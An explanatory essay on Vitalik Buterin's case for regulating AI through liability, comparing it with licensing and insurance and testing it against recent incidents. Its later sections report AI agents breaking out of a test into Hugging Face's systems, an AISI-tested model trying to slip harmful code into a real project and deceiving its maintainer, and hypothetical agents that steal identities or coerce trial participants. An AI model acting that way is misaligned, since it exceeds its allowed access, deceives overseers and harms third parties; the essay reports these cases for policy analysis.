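# Vitalik Buterin's case for regulating AI through liability

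## What d/acc is and why Buterin turned to regulation

Vitalik Buterin is a programmer and essayist best known for co-founding Ethereum, the second most valuable blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers keep without a central owner). He started it at 19, and according to Fortune (2023), his influence has since spread well beyond cryptocurrency to debates about technology and the future.

One of those arguments is about how governments should regulate AI. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) asked which rules he would support if superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field) were perhaps five years away. His first answer was liability, the legal duty to pay for damage one has caused. His second, in case lawsuits proved too weak, was a worldwide "soft pause" on the computing power available to AI. Neither proposal appears in the essay where he laid out his philosophy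 about a year earlier.

### Easy defence and free government

D/acc is short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technology while favouring tools that protect people over those that help them attack, and tools that spread power over those that concentrate it. Buterin coined the name in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a reply to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The name plays on "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to progress as fast as possible. Buterin shares much of that enthusiasm. He points out that on a chart of life expectancy, even the world wars look small next to a century of gains from better food, sanitation and medicine. He makes an exception for AI because he sees it as a new kind of mind that could overtake ours.

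The defences he has in mind are mostly mundane, including air filters and fast vaccines against pandemics, secure chips in phones, and satellite internet that keeps working in a war. For what he calls "info defense", he likes Community Notes, Twitter's fact-checking system, which shows notes that users across the political spectrum approve of.

Buterin cares so much about defence largely for political reasons. He argues that where attack is easy, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe, and sooner or later someone offers protection and takes permanent control. People have less need of a protector where defence is easy. His main example is Switzerland, which hands much of its power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and where many locals do not know who the president is. He thinks it has been able to stay that way partly because its mountains make it so hard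 to invade. He also cites the stateless highland societies of Zomia, in Asia, and contrasts both examples with the open Eurasian steppe.

This historical argument is thin, since Buterin himself gives part of the credit to Swiss political strategy, and North Korea is mountainous but not free. An example from his own work supports the point better. He once advised Gitcoin Grants, a fund that supports public projects in the Ethereum world, and after some Twitter influencers collected large sums, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. Many people hated the idea. Buterin concluded that communities find it much harder to respond to bad things than to reward good ones, which is why even democratic organisations tend to leave that job to a central board. Good defences let a society avoid some of those fights. For example, nobody has to go after superspreaders if vaccines arrive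 quickly.

Each part of the name also rules out an alternative. Without defence, giving everyone powerful AI leaves attackers with the advantage. Without decentralization, the central authority may itself become the danger; Buterin cites the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. Without acceleration, whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead, though Buterin grants that restraint can work for a while, as it has with nuclear weapons.

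### Why he distrusted licensing

The 2023 essay discusses AI regulation only briefly and mostly critically. Buterin had polled people on three social media platforms, asking whether they would rather see one body monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see AI delayed by ten years for everyone. He ran three polls on each platform, with the monopolist being a corporation, a government or a multinational body. Most respondents chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

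Buterin concedes that each poll was small but thinks the uniform result makes up for it. It only partly does. The answer stayed the same when the platform and the monopolist changed, so it did not depend on one wording. But it could still reflect who answered, since people who follow a founder of Ethereum are presumably warier of central control than most. The polls also forced a choice between two options, so they cannot show how many people wanted neither.

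Under a licensing scheme, nobody may build or release an AI without a regulator's prior permission. Buterin thought the public resists such schemes because they restrict AI to fewer people, and it does not want anyone to monopolize something so powerful. He feared that even if licensing lowered the risk of extinction, it would raise the risk of permanent totalitarian rule. He asked, without answering, whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with a medical exception, might be more popular, especially if governments also required developers to open-source the models that remained legal.

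He also did not trust competition to keep AI companies in balance. Ethereum's community had cut the share of its dominant software client from above 70 percent to under 45 percent, but only through deliberate effort, and he expected a lead in superintelligent AI to be much harder to reverse. His preferred solution was to build tools that work closely with people and, eventually, to merge human minds with machines, but that would take a long time.

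So the 2023 essay criticises licensing and never mentions liability. The liability proposal dates from January 2025.

The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, recommended the essay in *AISN #27* as a thoughtful view of protective technology. The scientist Michael Nielsen also admired it but saw a gap in Buterin's claim that profit alone will not steer technology in the right direction. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) noted that Buterin "doesn't really specify" what changes to markets would do so. Nielsen mentioned a price on carbon as a comparison. Liability is similar, since it makes a company bear costs that would otherwise fall on strangers.

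### The five-year problem

In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Buterin raised an objection to his own long list of defences. He said the list might be the most important thing in the world for someone who expects superintelligence in fifty years, but "if you have five-year timelines, then what's the point?" He called that a fair critique.

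He replied that nobody knows the date. He gave some weight to five years, some to fifty and some to five hundred, and thought it sensible to work across the whole range. He added that even in the five-year case, someone who wins a delay needs an idea of what to do with it, and defensive technology supplies one. That is a decent reason to keep building defences, but it leaves open how a government could win the delay.

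Wiblin pressed Buterin for a policy that would make AI safer and that people who distrust governments could accept. Buterin called this "a challenging one" and offered several partial ideas over the conversation, such as exempting any AI that runs on ordinary consumer hardware. He also saw merit in the British government's approach of first learning how to evaluate models and delaying heavier regulation until a critical moment. But he acknowledged that this moment may not be obvious when it comes. Governments had a clear line to enforce with nuclear weapons, and he could not name one for AI.

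Buterin also felt less urgency then. He told Wiblin that AI had advanced less in the year to March 2024 than in the year before, and that he had lowered his estimate of the chance of a terrible outcome from about 10 percent to 8 or 9 percent.

By January 2025, Buterin had decided that the critique needed a proper answer. He called it the most compelling argument against his 2023 essay and credited it to the AI safety community. According to this argument, AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, looks about three years away, and superintelligence another three after that. Good defences will take longer to build, so speeding up the good is not enough. Governments must also "slow down the bad", with rules strong enough to upset powerful people. Buterin admitted that he had offered nothing on that side beyond "vague appeals" not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

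The argument is stronger for some defences than for others. AI speeds up programming, as Buterin noted in the same essay, so computer security might improve fast enough to matter. Better ventilation in most of the world's buildings seems less likely to arrive in time, as do the brain implants on which his long-term plan relies. Wiblin had already told him that the implants would probably come too late.

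Since then, the short timelines have become more central to the debate. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants slower research and more openness from AI labs. It also wants power spread across more companies and countries, which is close to Buterin's own concern. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) observed that AI had gone from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis in two years. He described one camp that expects a change on the scale of the industrial revolution and another that thinks world-threatening AI may be less than three years away. He claimed no more than medium confidence himself, but he can need a policy for the five-year case without believing in it.

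### Two cautions about new rules

Before proposing anything, Buterin explained his worries about AI regulation in general. His main example was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train or more than $10 million to fine-tune (adapt with further training). The bill would have required developers to take safety-testing measures before release and made them liable if they took too little care.

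Buterin disagreed with the many opponents who called the bill a threat to open-source AI, because its thresholds were so high that even Meta's Llama 3 probably fell below them. He objected instead that the bill, like most regulation, was "overfitted to the present-day situation". It used training cost as a measure of danger, which was already failing. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained V3, a state-of-the-art model, for only $6 million. Newer systems such as OpenAI's o1 were also shifting the expense from training to inference, the computation a model performs each time someone uses it.

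The $6 million figure covers only V3's final training run, at an assumed rental price for the chips. DeepSeek's engineers left out earlier research and experiments, so the company spent more in total. This weakens Buterin's point less than it might seem to, because SB 1047 also counted only the computing for a training run, at market rates, and excluded the research behind it. V3 would have fallen well below the bill's cost threshold.

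Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. One of his reasons resembled Buterin's. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its thresholds are based on the computation used in training and the developer's revenue, not the cost of training. Developers are penalised for failing to meet those duties, not for harm their models cause.

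Overfitting is a good argument against writing a number into a statute but a weaker one against rules that apply before release, because a legislature can let an agency revise the number every year. The agency would then have a lot of discretion over who may build AI, and Buterin's older complaint about concentrated power would apply again.

His other caution is that if a superintelligence ever causes a catastrophe, the people responsible will most likely be in a military, yet any government passing a safety law will by default exempt its own forces and the companies that work closely with them. The first claim is a judgement, which he supports with the record of militaries in biosecurity and the spread of military AI in Ukraine and Gaza. The second is easier to check, at least in Europe, where the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.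 Buterin acknowledges that liability does not fix this, because it leaves out militaries and other actors "above the law". He used the two cautions to look for rules that would suffer least from such problems, and liability does well at least on overfitting.

### Liability and licensing

Suppose a company releases a model that helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers. Under licensing, a regulator would have decided beforehand whether to allow the release. Under liability, the company can release the model when it likes and the hospital can sue afterwards, so any protection comes from the company's fear of a lawsuit. Whether the company has to pay depends on the liability standard, and Buterin does not say which he wants. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care, for instance by skipping tests that a reasonable developer would have run. This is easier on careful companies,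 but a court has to decide what proper care means in a field that changes every few months. Under strict liability, the company pays however careful it was, so the court does not have to make that judgment.

Neither standard needs a threshold in dollars or computing power, which appeals to Buterin because he worries about overfitting. He adds that libertarian-leaning economists often favour liability for this reason. Some people treat it as a reason to have no other regulation at all. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants AI companies to pay for the damage they cause, but Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, objects that the case against regulation "simply doesn't follow", since liability is pointless without rules suited to AI. SB 1047 combined testing before release with liability after harm. Buterin does not treat the two as alternatives either,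 since he keeps the soft pause in reserve. He thinks the hospital should first sue the person who used the model.

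## Why Buterin would make users liable first

Buterin starts with users because they decide what an AI does. A developer usually cannot tell whether a given customer will use a model to write hospital software or to attack a hospital, but the customer knows. Buterin therefore thinks user liability is the most "incentive-compatible" option. Economists call a rule incentive-compatible when people serve its purpose by following their own interests.

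Buterin expects users who must pay for any harm their AI does to prefer one that follows instructions and checks back often over one that pursues its own projects. He calls the first kind a mecha suit for the human mind, after the giant piloted robots of Japanese science fiction. It keeps responding to its user, so it would cause a catastrophe only if the user wanted one. He considers the second kind, "self-sustaining intelligent life", the most likely to go rogue. User liability would favour the first kind without requiring officials to define an unsafe design.

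Making users liable first would also have fewer side effects. A developer that had to pay for everything its customers did might protect itself by keeping the model secret, checking identities, monitoring what people type and refusing to serve whole regions of the world. Buterin fears all of these, along with quiet deals between governments and companies to shut people out, as when banks close the accounts of unwelcome customers. A developer has less reason to do any of this if the user pays. The investment firm a16z similarly predicts in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* that developers who had to pay for misuse would cap their products' features and limit who could use them. The firm invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible.

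But user liability also requires some identity checks. A hospital cannot sue an attacker it cannot identify, so someone, most obviously the company that runs the model, has to keep records that link the harm to a person.

### Whether users control agents

Buterin's premise that the user decides exactly what to do with the AI fits a chatbot, which answers one request at a time. It fits an agent less well, because an agent carries out long tasks on its own and chooses the steps. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides the easiest way is to steal people's identities, and it hides the theft so well that a careful user would not notice.

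This user gave the agent its goal but did not choose the crime it committed. He took reasonable care, so he would owe nothing under a negligence rule. Strict liability would make him pay even though he could have prevented the crime only by not using the agent. Weil would make the developer pay in such a case.

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company, with no direct human instruction. OpenAI was both the user and the developer of the models, so it made little difference which of the two was liable.

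It would have mattered in another case that July, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was using models built by outside companies. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nearly all of these actions came from Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In the most serious case, the model tried to get harmful code into a real software project and to deceive its maintainer, though AISI had never told it to deceive anyone.

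AISI did not decide exactly what the agent would do, but it set many of the conditions. It gave the agent open internet access, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, and had no live monitoring built for the exercise. In some runs it also set up the task wrongly, which made success within the rules look impossible to the agent. AISI has since begun to add tighter network controls and live monitoring, precautions that a user afraid of lawsuits might have taken earlier. The conditions were unusual, and AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

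Users can reduce the danger even when they do not control each step. The security expert Bruce Schneier offers a better basis for holding them liable. In *AI and Liability* (2026), he argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, making them responsible for it as a company is for the writers it hires. Employers choose, instruct and supervise their staff, even though they do not decide everything their staff do. This reasoning suits a bank with a compliance department better than someone with a monthly subscription and no way to inspect the agent's work.

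The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for AI, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that American law has not settled whether the company that built a model or the business that used it would pay for harm. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. Weil, whom Stanciuc quotes, warned that when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it, existing law may hold nobody responsible.

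### Users who cannot pay

Even a user in full control may be judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay for the damage or too hard to find. This matters before anything goes wrong, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a task has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm, which is the chance multiplied by the damage, is $100,000. A $20,000 precaution would remove the risk, so it is worth buying. But a user with $100,000 in assets cannot lose more than that, so his expected loss is $10 and he doesn't buy it. A firm with $2 billion would have to pay for all the damage, so its expected loss is the full $100,000 and it buys the precaution.

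If *p* is the chance of the harm, *H* its size and *W* the defendant's wealth, the defendant's expected loss is *p* times the smaller of *H* and *W*. In this example, the precaution pays for itself only for users with at least $200 million. People may fear bankruptcy or prison more than the formula implies, but few would spend $20,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of either.

Buterin accepts the objection but thinks it can be taken too far. He replies that some users are too small to sue, but the average customer of an AI developer is not, and such customers will want assurance that the product will not expose them to lawsuits. In the example, the $2 billion firm would pay up to $100,000 extra for a model with the precaution built in, so a developer that wanted the sale would have good reason to include it.

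This works best if the developer sells everyone the same model, because small users then get the safer version too. If the protection is an optional extra, they may keep using the riskier version. Where a single user could cause a catastrophe, it is also a mistake to focus on the average customer, because that user could be a criminal group with no assets and no interest in legal assurance.

In a discussion of *Principles for Product Liability with Application to AI* on the forum LessWrong, one contributor points out that a single design change can save every user from having to be constantly careful. That favours making the developer pay for harm that users cause by mistake. But users can easily refrain from deliberate misuse, while a designer trying to prevent it has to outwit an intelligent opponent. Buterin's case for holding users liable first is therefore strongest when the harm is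 malicious, although malicious users are also the most likely to hide from a court.

Buterin would make users liable first, but not only users. He concludes that someone in the chain with the resources must also have a reason to take care, and he names deployers and developers as the obvious candidates.

### Harms too large for any company

Making a rich developer liable works in the $1 billion example but not for the catastrophes that worry Buterin most. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has a one in a million chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. A developer worth $500 billion can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $0.5 million. It would turn down a $1 million precaution that removed the whole risk, even though the expected benefit to the world would be ten times the cost.

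In an extreme case, an AI disaster would leave nobody to sue. Weil's paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation to be feasible. Weil gave an example of how this affects companies in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. A project with a one in a million chance of destroying the world and a 50 percent chance of earning $100 billion is a good bet for the company but a terrible one for everybody else.

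Buterin says that libertarian-leaning economists often support liability, but he does not name them. Robin Hanson fits the description, and he had joined Buterin and Eli Dourado in the *d/acc closing panel* (2024) two months before the essay appeared. In *Foom Liability*, Hanson had already proposed strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages, which are payments on top of the victim's actual loss. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people are, but he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk is high and impose little burden if it is low.

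Insurance works well in the $1 billion example. If the law required the user to hold a $1 billion policy, an insurer that charged the expected cost would charge $100,000 to a user without the precaution and almost nothing to a user with it. The user would either buy the precaution or give up the task. Weil sees another advantage in insurers' professional caution, since a developer whose managers dismiss the risk still has to convince an insurer. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), a talk announcement, describes a version in which the amount of insurance a company needs would rise with its model's dangerous capabilities.

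But Weil told AXRP that current insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. Filan calculated that this would cover about 1,000 deaths, since American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million. In the $10 trillion example, a $10 billion policy would raise the money available from $500 billion to $510 billion, and the expected payout from $500,000 to $510,000. A LessWrong response to Hanson, also titled *Foom Liability*, proposed that the most ambitious labs carry insurance for $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Even $100 billion of insurance would raise the expected payout to only $600,000, compared with an expected harm of $10 million.

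Insurance also brings back some of what Buterin wanted to avoid. An insurer that covers users will want to know who they are and what they are doing. If the developer has to buy the policy, a regulator must decide how much coverage to require, and could block a release by setting the amount high enough. Weil thinks this is better than licensing because an insurer would judge the risk instead of an official making a yes-or-no decision, but small developers might not notice much difference.

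### Charging for near misses

Punitive damages are meant to reach the harms that insurance cannot. Since nobody can collect for the catastrophe itself, a court would charge the company extra for a smaller accident that could have become one. Hanson proposed a formula:

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*<sup>*N*</sup>

Here *D* is what the defendant owes, and *H* is the harm to the victims. *M* and *F* are constants the law would set, with *M* above zero and *F* above one. *N* is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. The conditions are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had undergone a great change in values, fought its owners for control, stole from others, and that its owners monitored it negligently.

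If *M* is $1 million, *F* is 5, and the victims lost $1 million, for example, the company owes $250 million with three conditions and $1.25 billion with four, so a dispute about whether its monitoring was negligent could be worth $1 billion. Weil said that Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil doubted that the formula would limit it much, because many of the conditions are matters of degree. He also thought it arbitrary to weight them equally.

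Weil would have the jury estimate the uninsurable risk that the company took. His example is an AI that runs a clinical trial and, when it cannot recruit enough people honestly, uses deception and coercion. A few hundred people fall ill and sue. The company would pay for their injuries, plus an amount for the chance that such a system might have done something far worse.

In the earlier example, suppose the flaw that has a one in a million chance of causing the $10 trillion disaster also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a smaller accident. If the company would owe $10 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, its expected cost is $10 million, equal to the expected harm of the disaster, so it has a reason to buy the precaution.

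But the company still cannot pay more than its $500 billion. The expected cost therefore reaches $10 million only if the smaller accident has a chance of at least 1 in 50,000, which is 20 times the chance of the disaster. The method fails if these near misses are rarer than that.

Hanson expects near misses to be common. His foom scenario requires many separate things to go wrong, so there should be many more cases in which only some of them do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, said of a worldwide version of Hanson's scheme, "I could see it actually helping." But an AI good at hiding its intentions might behave well until it could succeed, and then there would be no smaller accident to punish. Weil acknowledged to AXRP that some kinds of disaster may come without near misses and would need other policies.

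Weil also concedes, in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore set the highest damages where preventing the small accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely. Somebody would have to estimate that connection, and each side would bring its own experts. Weil thinks juries can be quite inaccurate as long as their errors don't lean one way, because companies respond to the award they expect on average. That is reasonable for car accidents, where companies can estimate the average from thousands of verdicts, but less convincing for near-catastrophes, of which there may be only a handful.

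American law is a further obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to the victim's ordinary damages. Weil said he would not count on judges to change this. A state legislature could drop the recklessness requirement, but the constitutional limit might remain.

The AISI incident exposes a different gap, because it was a near miss in the ordinary sense but does not seem to have left an injured person who could sue, as Weil's scheme requires. The model had deceived people while acting as an agent, and the institute admitted weaknesses in its own monitoring, so several of Hanson's conditions were arguably present. But a human reviewer refused the harmful code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it said the margin in several cases had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance. With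 the constants above, Hanson's formula would still produce $125 million for three conditions and no harm, because *M* is positive. However, he proposed it for cases where an AI had caused harm, and a court would need someone with the right to bring the claim.

Liability can still deter a company when luck plays some part in whether its mistakes hurt anyone. A company deciding whether to release a model does not know if a careful stranger will catch its mistakes, so the prospect of a lawsuit may still influence it. But if most mistakes injure nobody, the awards in the remaining cases have to be larger to deter as much, and they are more likely to exceed what the company can pay.

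The incident also raises a problem with putting users first. If the code had caused damage, AISI would have been the first defendant, ahead of Anthropic, which had built the model. Yet AISI was running the test to find dangerous behaviour and chose to publish what it found.

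## Liability for deployers, developers and owners of hacked equipment

Buterin extends liability to deployers and developers because both are easy to find and have a lot of influence over how safe a model is. Deployers can refuse requests or close accounts, and developers decide how to train and test the model. But he also warns that these powers can lead to surveillance and blacklisted customers, so he needs some limit on how far the law can make companies use them.

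### The "tax" on control

Buterin sets the limit with a principle he calls a "tax" on control. People may build things they do not control, but if they do control what they build, "20% of the control has to be used for our purposes", meaning the public's. The figure seems to be only illustrative, and Buterin does not explain how a court would measure it.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch what the model does and switch it off. It already uses this power for its own benefit, such as when it cuts off customers who don't pay. The law would expect it to use some of that power to protect strangers, and would make it pay for the damage if it failed. Someone who publishes a model for anyone to download can neither monitor it nor switch it off afterwards, so this liability, which works as a tax on control, would not apply to them.

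This does seem to reward companies for giving up control of their models. Suppose, with invented figures, that liability would cost a company $50 million a year on a model it hosts. If hosting earns $500 million a year, the company will keep hosting and pay. But a company that mainly sells chips might earn only $20 million from hosting. It would do better to stop, and it might then publish the model to attract buyers for its chips. That would be fine for most software, and Buterin would probably welcome it because it spreads power, but it would be terrible for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

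One repair that would fit Buterin's principle is that a court could ask whether the developer acted reasonably in publishing a model, since it had complete control over the model until then. Buterin does not propose this, and it would bring back some of the pressure towards secrecy that he wants to avoid.

### Open-weight models

Buterin's argument relies on his view that there is a high chance the most powerful models will be closed, in which case there will be a deployer and a developer to sue. If they are open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, he says deployer liability would do little good but also little harm. He adds that people usually have to fine-tune an open model before it will do what its developer trained it to refuse, which is at least a "speed-bump".

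The forecast has held so far. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all are closed. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind.

A lead of some months is not very reassuring, though. A downloadable model may be able to do the following year whatever a closed model can do in July, and a criminal only needs a model that is good enough. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) similarly considers restrictions on what models can do academic if equally capable open models are available. Deployer and developer liability may therefore delay a danger without covering it when it returns in an open model.

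Open models also have defensive uses that a harsher rule could prevent. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models at the time. The tax on control is much milder because it does not apply to the publisher of an open model.

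### The German ruling and the EU directive

Some courts already hold deployers responsible for what their AI tells people. In June 2026 a German court ruled that Google is liable for the AI summaries it shows above its search results. According to Schneier, the court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business and rejected Google's arguments that users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. He thinks the ruling could be devastating for the feature if it stands, because tests found mistakes in about 10 percent of the summaries.

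Google both built the AI and offered it to the public, so the ruling does not show how a court would divide liability between a developer and a separate deployer. In an older Canadian case that is closer to that question, Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount, and the airline argued that the bot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal made the airline honour the promise. Both cases concern false statements by a company's own AI, and a court could accept both rulings without deciding who is liable when a customer's agent attacks a stranger.

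The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further towards holding developers liable. It treats software as a product, including AI that people use over the internet, and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for harm from a defect. The victim still has to prove the defect and that it caused the harm, but courts can presume either when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. National governments have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into their own law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The old rules, which date from 1985, still apply to models released earlier.

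The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for any defect. Someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market can become liable as its manufacturer, which might apply to a business that fine-tunes an open model and sells the result. It is less clear whether the open-source exemption covers a company that gives away its model's weights to attract paying customers.

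The law also has a rule similar to Buterin's tax. A manufacturer can normally escape liability if the defect did not exist when the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software or updates still under its control. A developer that can patch its model therefore keeps a responsibility that a volunteer who publishes a model never had.

But the directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for injury, property damage and the loss of data they do not use professionally, so Hugging Face could not have used it to recover the cost of the break-in.

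### Making owners pay for hijacked equipment

Buterin proposes making the owners and operators of equipment liable if an AI takes it over, for example by hacking it, and uses it to do something catastrophically harmful. They would be liable even if they never chose to use AI. He considers the idea under-explored and likes it partly because it would reach defendants with money. It would also give everyone who runs important machines a reason to secure them.

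A company that neglects its security often bears only a small part of the resulting losses. Suppose that a firm could close a hole in its server for $1,000, that the hole exposes the firm itself to an expected loss of $200, and that an AI using the server could do an expected $5,000 of harm to other people. The firm leaves the hole open. If it were also liable for the harm to others, its expected loss would be $5,200 and it would close the hole. Officials would not have to tell it which security product to buy, and makers of good products would gain customers. Liability could therefore lead companies to fund defence without government spending.

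Making owners liable for hacked equipment works best for computers. It would also affect some biological equipment, since a laboratory with a machine that makes DNA would have to consider what an intruder might make with it. But an AI that spreads a disease does not take over the badly ventilated offices where people catch it, so the owners of those offices would not be liable and would have no new reason to buy air filters. Much of the biological defence Buterin wants would need another source of money.

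For information, he gives the example of Taiwan, which has been experimenting with liability for false advertising, and suggests that this can encourage people to defend against deception. He does not name the law, but he probably means Taiwan's 2024 act against fraud, under which online platforms that fail to deal properly with scam advertisements can share liability for the victims' losses. This is quite similar to his proposal, since the platform did not write the advertisement and the owner of a hijacked server did not plan the attack, but either could have made the harm less likely.

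### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Legal economists often recommend placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", Guido Calabresi's term for whoever can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. The owner is sometimes that person, especially if the machine has a weak password or has gone months without an update. But suppose 10,000 firms run the same program with the same hidden flaw. If each spends $1,000 on protection, the total is $10 million, while the program's maker might have fixed the flaw for $100,000. Under Buterin's rule, the owners would be liable, and the maker would pay nothing unless the owners could recover the money from it. Under the EU directive, by contrast, a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes an injured person by blaming the hacker who exploited a defect in its product.

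The developer of the attacking AI may be able to prevent the harm at even lower cost, since one better-contained test could save thousands of other companies from having to repel the AI. A sensible version of the proposal would therefore make owners liable for failures they could have fixed at reasonable cost and leave the rest to developers and software makers. Buterin does not say whether owners should face negligence or strict liability. The choice matters more for owners than for developers, because many owners could do nothing about an unknown flaw.

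The proposal also seems to punish victims, which the law already does to some extent. HSF Kramer points out that under European data protection rules a hacked company is still the regulated party, whoever or whatever attacked it. The company has to notify the regulator of a personal data breach, within 72 hours where feasible, and may face questions about its own security. Making the company pay for a catastrophe that someone else's AI caused with its machines would be a much bigger step, but victims can already owe legal duties to others.

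Small operators are a harder problem for Buterin. A hobbyist who runs a server at home cannot pay for the damage from a catastrophe and may not be able to afford much security. Many would respond to the risk by closing their servers and renting space from Amazon or Google. This would concentrate control of the internet, contrary to his philosophy's aim of spreading it. He limits the proposal to catastrophic harm, which should spare most people from ordinary lawsuits. He also warns against being "too enthusiastic about putting liability everywhere" and says that freedom lets "the little guy" innovate without fear of being sued. An exemption for consumer equipment would fit that warning, but it would leave millions of poorly secured machines for an AI to use.

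Companies might also hide breaches, because a company that would be liable for whatever an intruder does has a reason to remove it quietly. This secrecy can harm others, since the same AI may be attacking other companies. Legislators could reduce liability for owners who report breaches quickly and increase it for those who conceal them, but owners would still have to trust a court to apply the reduction, perhaps years later.

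### The attack on Hugging Face

In November 2026, scholars at a Harvard Law School forum discussed what the attack on Hugging Face reveals about how government should respond, according to Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026). The attack is a good test of Buterin's rules because the main facts about responsibility are fairly clear.

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test for which it had reduced their usual safety refusals. One of the models was an unreleased research prototype. Hugging Face's first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials but no sign of tampering with the models and datasets the company offers the public. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials.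 It later said the intruder had accessed five customer datasets.

User liability and developer liability would both apply to OpenAI. Deployer liability adds little, because OpenAI was not offering the test as a service. The choice between negligence and strict liability matters more. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* describes a dispute over whether this was the first autonomous attack by an AI agent or a human failure to isolate a test properly. Under negligence, OpenAI would want to convince the court that nobody could have foreseen the accident, whereas under strict liability it would pay whichever account is correct.

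Developers can't rely on that argument indefinitely. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), said it should be easier to prove that a company could have anticipated such an attack "now that it's begun to happen". Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School would not require that proof. His *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (2026) compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, for which American law imposes strict liability because some danger remains however careful people are. He would let the victim claim the full amount from either the company hosting the model or its user. But he admits that courts have traditionally used this doctrine for physical injury and damage, and Hugging Face mostly lost secrets and working time.

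The equipment-owner rule would not apply to what happened, because the harm was nowhere near catastrophic. If the agents had gone on to shut down hospitals, the rule could have made Hugging Face a defendant alongside OpenAI, and perhaps a little-noticed company too. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the agents launched the main attack from an unsecured service that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. This customer fits the kind of owner Buterin has in mind, since securing the service would probably have cost little and its weakness mainly endangered somebody else. But Modal provided the infrastructure and the customer ran the code on it, so a statute covering "owners or operators" would have to specify which of them must pay.

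The case also shows why the rule must not discourage disclosure. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI identified itself five days later. *The five-day gap*, an article for law firms, notes that a victim may have to notify others before it can find out who attacked it. If announcing the attack had meant admitting liability for whatever the agents did next, Hugging Face's lawyers might have advised it to wait.

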